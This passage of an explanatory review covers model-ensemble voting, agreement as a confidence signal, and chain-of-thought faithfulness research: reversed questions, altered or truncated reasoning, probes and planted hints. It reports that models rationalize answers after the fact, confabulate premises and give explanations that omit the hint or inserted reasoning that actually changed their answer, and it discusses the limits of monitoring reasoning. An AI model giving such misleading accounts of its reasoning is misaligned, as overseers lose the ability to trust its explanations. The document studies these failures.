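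They then compared the most diverse groups of five models with other groups of similar ability, which isolates the effect of diversity. When at least three of the five had to agree, the diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers and 72.4 right answers per 100 questions, while the other groups gave 12.7 and 71.6. That is about a tenth fewer errors, a modest gain of the kind Gorbett and colleagues' formula would suggest. Choosing models whose responses differed in meaning removed fewer errors.

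Developers choosing panels of models also have to balance diversity against accuracy. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, tested 12 models on medical exam questions. The five most accurate models together had an error rate of 17.0%. Choosing five models by how much each would add to the answers of those already chosen reduced the error rate to 16.3%. A simpler rule that rewarded accuracy and penalized similar answers brought in weak models, including one only 67% accurate, and its error rate leveled off at about 17.3%.

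Turkmen and colleagues also proved that adding models eventually stops helping. In their mathematical model, a question's difficulty for each AI model is partly shared and partly its own, and the correlation between these difficulties is ρ. If every model has accuracy α, even an unlimited number of them leaves an error rate of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On the medical questions the average correlation was 0.55. With models that are each 80% accurate, the error rate could then never fall below about 13%. This is the proportion of questions hard enough that each model is more likely to be wrong than right, the same limit that applied to very large juries.

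Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, found that accounting for shared errors did not make a voting method more accurate. They combined nine small models by estimating each one's reliability from how often it agreed with the others, without an answer key. A simple majority vote was right 63.0% of the time and the best single model 75.0%. Counting how often each answer appeared in repeated samples raised the group's accuracy to 71.4%, and weighting the models by estimated reliability raised it to 76.9%. The calculation assumes that the models err independently. They didn't, but accuracy fell slightly when Rozza and colleagues changed the calculation to allow for a tempting wrong answer that could attract several models at once.

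Weighting helped far more with Rozza and colleagues' models than with the nine judges. The judges were all between 64% and 72% accurate, so favoring some over others could gain little. But a simple vote among the models did 12 points worse than the best model.

### Agreement as a confidence score

Ignoring shared errors distorted Rozza and colleagues' confidence estimates much more. On average, their method gave its chosen answer a probability of 99.1%, but that answer was right only 76.9% of the time. Counting overlapping evidence more than once can greatly inflate the leading answer's odds without changing which answer leads.

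People who use agreement to decide which answers to check therefore need to know how often agreed answers are wrong. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured this for GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions. They asked each question again in altered forms, for example with the options reordered or the text translated, and scored how consistent the answers were. They counted a score of at least 0.8 out of 1 as high.

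| Consistency | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Low | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

High consistency multiplies the odds that an answer is right by only about 1.5, because most wrong answers were consistent too. Agreement therefore adds little to what the model's general accuracy already suggests. Low consistency multiplies the odds of an error by more than 5, so it is a good reason to check an answer. But checking only the inconsistent answers would miss 60% of the errors. Requiring perfect consistency would barely help, since for most of the consistent errors the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

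Asking the other model wouldn't have solved the problem either. Both models were consistently wrong on 159 of their 4,264 shared items. If their failures had been independent, that number would have been about 45. Hard questions probably account for part of the excess, but a user who sees two models agree usually can't tell whether the question was hard.

More elaborate confidence scores don't seem to improve the vote. Althoubi tried weighting each sample by signs of confidence such as its length or the probability the model assigned to its answer. Across 280 combinations of method, model and test, no weighting reliably beat a plain majority.

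Zhang and colleagues recommend checking a small sample of agreed answers by hand before relying on agreement. If 100 agreed answers chosen at random are all right, the error rate among all such answers is probably below 3%. The sample has to come from the same kind of question as the answers being relied on, because the share of errors that were consistent varied from 48% on the easiest exam to 83% on calculations from financial tables. Redoing those calculations in a spreadsheet with the model's figures would catch an arithmetic error that the model repeats every time, but not figures taken from the wrong row.

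## When an AI model's reasons follow its answer

A model that repeats the same wrong answer usually gives an argument for it each time. Reading the model's chain of thought may not reveal the mistake, because that text may have had little effect on the answer. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which a chain of thought reflects what produced the answer. Reasoning is *post-hoc* if the answer was already determined before the model began writing the reasoning, as in human rationalization.

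A model may reach its answer before its reasons, even when it writes the reasons first. It does a great deal of internal calculation to produce each word, and that calculation may already contain the answer before the model writes it.

Suppose a user asks a model whether 91 is prime. The equation 7 × 13 = 91 appeared so often in its training data that the answer is settled before the model writes its reasons. It then writes that 91 is 7 × 13 and therefore not prime. This reasoning is post-hoc, but it is sound and reports what settled the answer. Now suppose the user adds that a professor thinks 91 is prime. The model agrees and explains that no number between 1 and 91 divides it. Again the answer came first, but the explanation omits the professor's opinion, and the argument is wrong. We therefore have to ask separately whether the answer came first, whether the explanation reports what settled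 it, and whether the argument is sound. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also notes that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful.

An argument can also be unsound when its conclusion is correct. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a competition problem that required finding every positive whole number *n* for which 2*a*^*n* + 3*b*^*n* = 4*c*^*n* has a solution in positive whole numbers. The model tried one example for *n* = 2, which failed, then wrote that a "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every *n* above 1. The answer is correct, but the text contains no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model called the step obviously invalid.

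### Asking the question both ways

An auditor can look for rationalization by reversing a question. Arcuschin and colleagues wrote 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where exactly one answer is Yes. They asked 15 models each question ten times and counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
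- Across similar questions, the model leaned toward Yes or No by at least 5 points.
- The correct answer to the version with lower accuracy went against that lean.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, allowed a short stretch of reasoning, had the lowest rate, 0.04%. GPT-4o-mini had the highest, about 13%.

In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to compare the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered No. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrongly answered No again, saying that "south of" means little for places on different continents. It answered No to the first question 198 times out of 200, and to the second 126 times. A reader who saw only one of the arguments might not notice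 anything odd.

Some flagged pairs could come from guessing. If a model guesses and answers No 60% of the time, ten answers to each version will produce a large enough gap, in the right direction, about 13% of the time. But when Arcuschin and colleagues collected many more answers from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the flagged pairs still qualified, whereas pairs flagged because of this kind of guessing rarely would. And even if a model guesses and then confidently cites facts, those facts aren't what produced the answer.

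Another possibility is that the wording of a question changes which facts the model recalls. If it recalls two different release dates for the same film, both chains of thought may accurately describe how it got its answers. In the typical model with enough flagged pairs to analyze, 52% of those pairs involved only a change of facts. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that these models chose facts to suit the answer, because the facts were right for one version of the question and wrong for the other. This is weak evidence, since their conditions for flagging pairs select those where the model does much better on one version. Varying recall less easily explains the lean toward Yes or No across many questions, or the 18% of flagged pairs where the model kept the same facts and changed its argument.

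The results also depend on how carefully the questions are worded. The rates were 3.2% to 19.6% on an earlier version of the questions and fell when Arcuschin and colleagues removed ambiguous pairs. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining pairs are ambiguous, so the two pairs behind the 0.04% figure may not be real failures.

Reversed questions, like the paired claims that exposed errors shared by two models, detect only contradictions. A model that always favored the more famous of two places would answer both versions consistently, so the test would not reveal that it had relied on fame.

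### Cutting or changing the reasoning

Another way to test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning is to alter that reasoning. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues took the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model and cut it short, inserted mistakes, reworded it, or replaced it with rows of dots.

In one problem, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four, so the correct answer was 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning, it calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%. The reasoning text clearly influenced that answer. On a set of algebra problems, the model's answer with its full reasoning differed from its answer without any more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 10% on three sets of science questions.

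Dots did not improve the model's answers, so the model was not simply benefiting from extra time to calculate. Rewording the reasoning made little difference either, which suggests that its exact wording did not carry hidden useful information. On most tasks, larger models depended less on their reasoning than smaller ones did.

Cutting the text shows whether the model's answer depends on it, but not whether the text is accurate. The sound explanation of why 91 isn't prime would look post-hoc on this test, because the model could have answered without it. Reasoning can also pass the test while leaving out something important. For example, a model might need its written arithmetic to reach an answer but never mention that a user's hint made it choose that method. Reasoning can also influence answers without making them much more accurate. On one set of logic questions, it often changed the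 model's answer but raised accuracy by only about one point.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that the model Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly, changed a single step in its reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and had the model continue from there. The planted error led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school mathematics, 22.3% on exam questions across many subjects, and 40.9% on a collection of harder reasoning tasks. The mathematics problems had received different kinds of errors from the others, so Jia and Mu also compared the same kind of error across tasks. Altered numbers led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time on difficult arithmetic, about 16 times as often as on school mathematics.

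Their conclusion that the model ignores its own reasoning on easy tasks, and that the reasoning therefore gives a monitor no information, is too strong. A model that corrects an error in its reasoning may still have relied on the rest of it, just as a student who corrects a misprint in her notes may still have relied on the rest of them. It was also hard to determine whether the model had ignored an error or noticed and corrected it. The share of recoveries that an AI judge classed as silently ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the judge's instructions.

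Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, turned such tests into scores. If *p* is the probability of the model's answer after its reasoning, and *p*₀ is the probability of the same answer with no reasoning, then

necessity = (log *p* − log *p*₀) / −(log *p* + log *p*₀)

A score of 0 means that the reasoning made no difference, and a score near 1 is meant to show that the answer depended on it. If reasoning raises the answer's probability from 10% to 90%, the score is 0.91. An increase from 90% to 99% still scores 0.83, although the model would have given that answer 90% of the time without the reasoning. A high score alone is therefore weak evidence of dependence. Liu and colleagues avoid some of this problem by comparing a model's scores with those of a healthy version.

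They calculate a second score by paraphrasing the reasoning, and a third by replacing it with reasoning about an unrelated problem. Paraphrasing should worsen the performance of a model that hides information in particular words, while unrelated text should have little effect on a model that uses its reasoning only as extra time to calculate. They trained models to have each fault, and could tell the faults apart using the scores. But they created post-hoc reasoning by putting the correct answer in the question, and a model that settles on an answer by itself may be harder to detect.

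### Reading the answer before the reasoning

Probes can test more directly whether the answer came first. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, recorded the internal activity of five small models just before each began to reason about yes-or-no questions. They then tested whether a probe could predict each model's final answer from this activity alone.

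They measured its success by *AUC*, the probability that the probe scores a random question the model will answer "yes" higher than a random one it will answer "no". An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last column of the table averages the change in accuracy over the five models.

| Task | AUC, lowest to highest | Average change in accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99 to 1.00 | +1.2 points |
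| Judging social behavior | 0.99 to 1.00 | −0.2 points |
| Judging claims about sports | 0.81 to 0.96 | +9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.69 to 0.88 | +9.7 points |

Cox and colleagues suggest that on logical deduction the models work out the answer while writing, which would explain why the probe does worse there. The averages across models fit this explanation, but the results for individual models don't. Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from reasoning on logical deduction, yet its answers were the easiest of the five models' to predict on that task. The smallest Gemma model gained nothing, and its answers were the hardest to predict. Weak models may answer logic questions partly at random, and no probe can predict random answers well.

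A model can still change an answer that a probe can predict. When Cox and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning about anachronisms with misleading reasoning, every model changed its answer more than half the time. The probe had predicted the original answers almost perfectly, so it must have been detecting something closer to a strong initial leaning than to a final decision.

They then pushed the models' internal activity toward the opposite answer while the models were writing. This often changed both the answer and the reasoning. Sometimes a model invented a premise, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player, to make an implausible sentence about him seem plausible. In other cases it stated only true facts but drew a conclusion that did not follow from them. Cox and colleagues call the invented premises "confabulation", which here means making up facts, not sincerely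 misreporting one's reasons.

The experiment shows that a model can argue for an answer imposed on it, but it is less clear that models normally work this way. Pushing the activity in random directions also changed some answers, though less often. The researchers kept pushing while the models wrote their answers, so they may have changed the final word directly rather than an earlier decision. The method changed few answers on the one model they tested that developers had specially trained to reason.

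Another weakness of probes that read a model partway through its reasoning is that they may detect only the next word when they seem to detect a decision. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several possible answers and trained probes to read its activity just before it first named a wrong one. The probes identified the name it was about to write 97% of the time, but its eventual answer only 22% of the time, when chance was 19%. But when Han and colleagues tested a different model on exam questions, the eventual answer was easier to read than the next one mentioned. The model, the task and the type of probe had all changed, so the researchers couldn't tell what caused the difference.

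How early a probe can read an answer also varies with the task. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that on easier questions, probes could read the answer from the start, well before a monitor could tell it from the text. On harder questions, the probes' confidence and the monitor's accuracy rose together. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a probe's AUC for a model's decision stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 for three quarters of the reasoning, hardly better than a prediction from the text alone, and reached 0.976 only at the end. By then the model had written its explanation, so a probe result that matches the stated reason may simply reflect that explanation.

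Even when the same internal concepts are active with and without written reasoning, they may not drive the answer. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap in five models, then removed the shared concepts to see how much the answer's probability fell. High overlap made a large fall only 8% more likely than usual. Some concepts that did drive answers never appeared in the written reasoning.

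### Planting a hint

For most questions, nobody knows what determined a model's answer, so it is hard to check whether the model's stated reasons include it. Researchers can get around this by adding a known influence to the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an early experiment in which biased prompts lowered models' accuracy by as much as 36%, while the models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

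In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) tested whether a probe or a reader of the text is better at detecting the influence of a hint. They gave three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with and without hints. A hint might be an expert's opinion, a label in the question's formatting, or an answer the model had supposedly already given. The last kind was the most effective.

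When a model chooses the hinted option, it may have followed the hint, or it may have chosen that option anyway. Mirtaheri and Belkin used the model's answer without the hint to tell which. Using only cases where the reasoning didn't mention the hint, they tested how well a probe and GPT-5-nano, a small model, could distinguish the two possibilities. Before the reasoning began, the probe did about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading the whole text. At the end of the reasoning, the probe did better than GPT-5-nano.

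The early probe's average AUC was only between 0.65 and 0.82 when it also had to rule out cases where the model would resist the hint. It may have been detecting uncertainty rather than rationalization. A model is probably more likely to follow a hint on a question it finds difficult, so a probe that only recognized difficult questions could do fairly well. A more capable monitor than GPT-5-nano might have found more in the text.

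In one test, Mirtaheri and Belkin used a probe to try to identify the hinted option itself from the activity of Qwen3-8B. The probe was right 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning, about as often as chance in the middle, and 95% of the time near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it prepares to answer. Han and colleagues' result suggests a simpler explanation, that the probe was detecting an option the model was about to write. But this can't be the full explanation, because the hint was still readable when the model's final answer was different.

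Changing an answer because of a hint can be good reasoning when the hint is evidence, as an expert's opinion is. The model's written explanation is unfaithful because it presents other considerations as the whole reason for the answer. Researchers can use hint tests to show this only for the influences they think to plant.

### Many routes to a chosen mistake

A model that already favors an answer tends to write a one-sided case for it. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) used the probabilities a model gave each option before reasoning to measure how strongly it favored an answer. When Mistral 7B strongly favored one answer to a common-sense question, its reasoning tended to be shorter, included less argument against the alternatives, and usually supported that answer. Mistral 7B's overall accuracy on the common-sense questions was slightly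 lower with reasoning than without.

Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, show how easily a model can produce different arguments for a conclusion chosen by someone else. They wanted realistic examples of students' mistakes for testing AI tutors, so they gave Claude Sonnet 4 about 2,200 school mathematics problems with wrong answers and asked for 12 separate arguments leading to each one. The model had to choose one plausible mistake and commit to it from the first sentence, without using words such as "wait" or "actually".

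An AI judge gave 67% of the 26,584 arguments the top score for realism. The researchers also hid the final answer and had another model, trained to follow flawed work, complete the argument. That model reached the intended wrong answer only 43% of the time. Many arguments that seemed to support a conclusion therefore didn't lead a reader to it.

Some arguments failed because the model solved the problem correctly and then changed the result to match the wrong answer it was required to reach. In one problem, Julia buys a package of spoons, her husband gives her 5 more, she uses 3, and she has 12 left. The model correctly calculated that the package held 10 spoons, then subtracted 6 for no good reason to reach the required answer of 4.

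Removing arguments that were unrealistic, didn't lead back to the answer, or repeated the same mistake left 1,848 problems with at least one argument. Just over half of these, or about 44% of all the problems, had two or more. So even if every *correct* answer had at least two such arguments, finding two would multiply the odds that an answer is correct by only about 2.3. A reader who can do the mathematics would learn much more by checking one of the arguments.

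All twelve arguments had to end in the same answer, unlike the samples in a self-consistency vote, so their agreement was no evidence that the answer was correct.

Telling a model to hide the answer doesn't make its reasoning more independent of that answer. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, studied reasoning that models write with the answer in view, which developers use to train other models. They measured how many of the answer's words appeared in the reasoning, and how much seeing the answer reduced the model's uncertainty about each next word. When they told the model not to reveal the answer, fewer of the answer's words appeared but the reasoning depended on the answer more, so checking only for those words would have made the reasoning seem better.

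Having the model first write an abstract outline, with steps such as planning and checking, reduced both kinds of dependence. Models trained on the resulting reasoning also scored up to 10 points higher on later tests than models trained on text that hid the answer.

### When written reasoning does change the answer

Other experiments show that written reasoning can strongly affect a model's answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. Without interference, each model included the expected item, here Albert Einstein, more than 99% of the time. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning as if the model had written it. Some sentences gave a plausible reason to leave Einstein out, such as that pseudoscientific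 groups had misused his name. Others gave the extreme reason that he was human and the model hated humans.

After the extreme reason, DeepSeek-R1 still included the expected item 26% of the time, and two Qwen models did so about 8% of the time. This is good evidence that models use their reasoning, at least when it includes a direct instruction. Ordinary reasoning seldom includes one that direct and may have less influence.

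The researchers then asked the models why they had left the item out. The models gave the extreme reason between 1% and 18% of the time, and the plausible one between 14% and 71%. Otherwise they gave unrelated explanations, such as that Einstein overshadowed other scientists. These rates may be somewhat too low, because the researchers describe asking the question after every altered response, including those that still named the item. If DeepSeek-R1 gave the plausible reason only when it had followed it, its rate in those cases would be 63% instead of 35%. But this doesn't explain why the models so rarely gave the extreme reason.

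In its reasoning, the model in this experiment stated what had changed the list, but it usually left this out of the explanation it gave afterwards. Someone who wants to know why a model gave an answer should therefore read its original reasoning, if available, before asking for an explanation.

Written reasoning is also more likely to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that found this, and the finding fits Jia and Mu's results on harder tasks. A person can multiply 6 by 7 without writing anything, but will usually need paper for 4,827 times 963, and the written working shows how they got the answer.

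This helps explain why more capable models can look both less and more faithful. As a model improves, it can answer more questions without written reasoning, so it will depend less on that reasoning in tests that use a fixed set of questions. Training for reasoning may have the opposite effect. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes research in which dependence on written reasoning varied with how much calculation a task required and how the model was trained, rather than with the model's size. In Arcuschin and colleagues' tests, reasoning models were also generally more faithful. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was slightly less faithful when it was allowed much more reasoning, because it sometimes invented reasons for an answer where, with less reasoning, it had said that it lacked information.

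The newest models in these studies were also harder to mislead. Ikram and colleagues gave several models a student's flawed work and told them to continue it without correcting anything. Claude Opus 4.6 still reached the correct answer about 70% of the time, compared with 34% to 39% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Planted errors are therefore a less useful test of strong models, because a model that can correct the error may reach the right answer without ignoring its own reasoning.

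Most of the other tests used older models or ones with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Probes require access to a model's internal activity, and Hao and colleagues left out closed models because their developers don't publish the full reasoning. The percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to the strongest current models, which may need written reasoning on different questions and for different reasons.

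An unfaithful explanation can still help a reader judge an answer. When Cox and colleagues forced models to give wrong answers, many of the arguments contained a false premise or a conclusion that did not follow. A careful reader could spot either flaw without knowing the model's internal process. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore recommend using chains of thought to identify unreliable answers rather than to confirm reliable ones.

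Suppose a model rationalizes 20% of its answers. A reader finds a serious flaw in 30% of the rationalized arguments and 5% of the others. Finding a flaw raises the probability that an answer was rationalized from 20% to 60%, but finding none lowers it only to about 16%.
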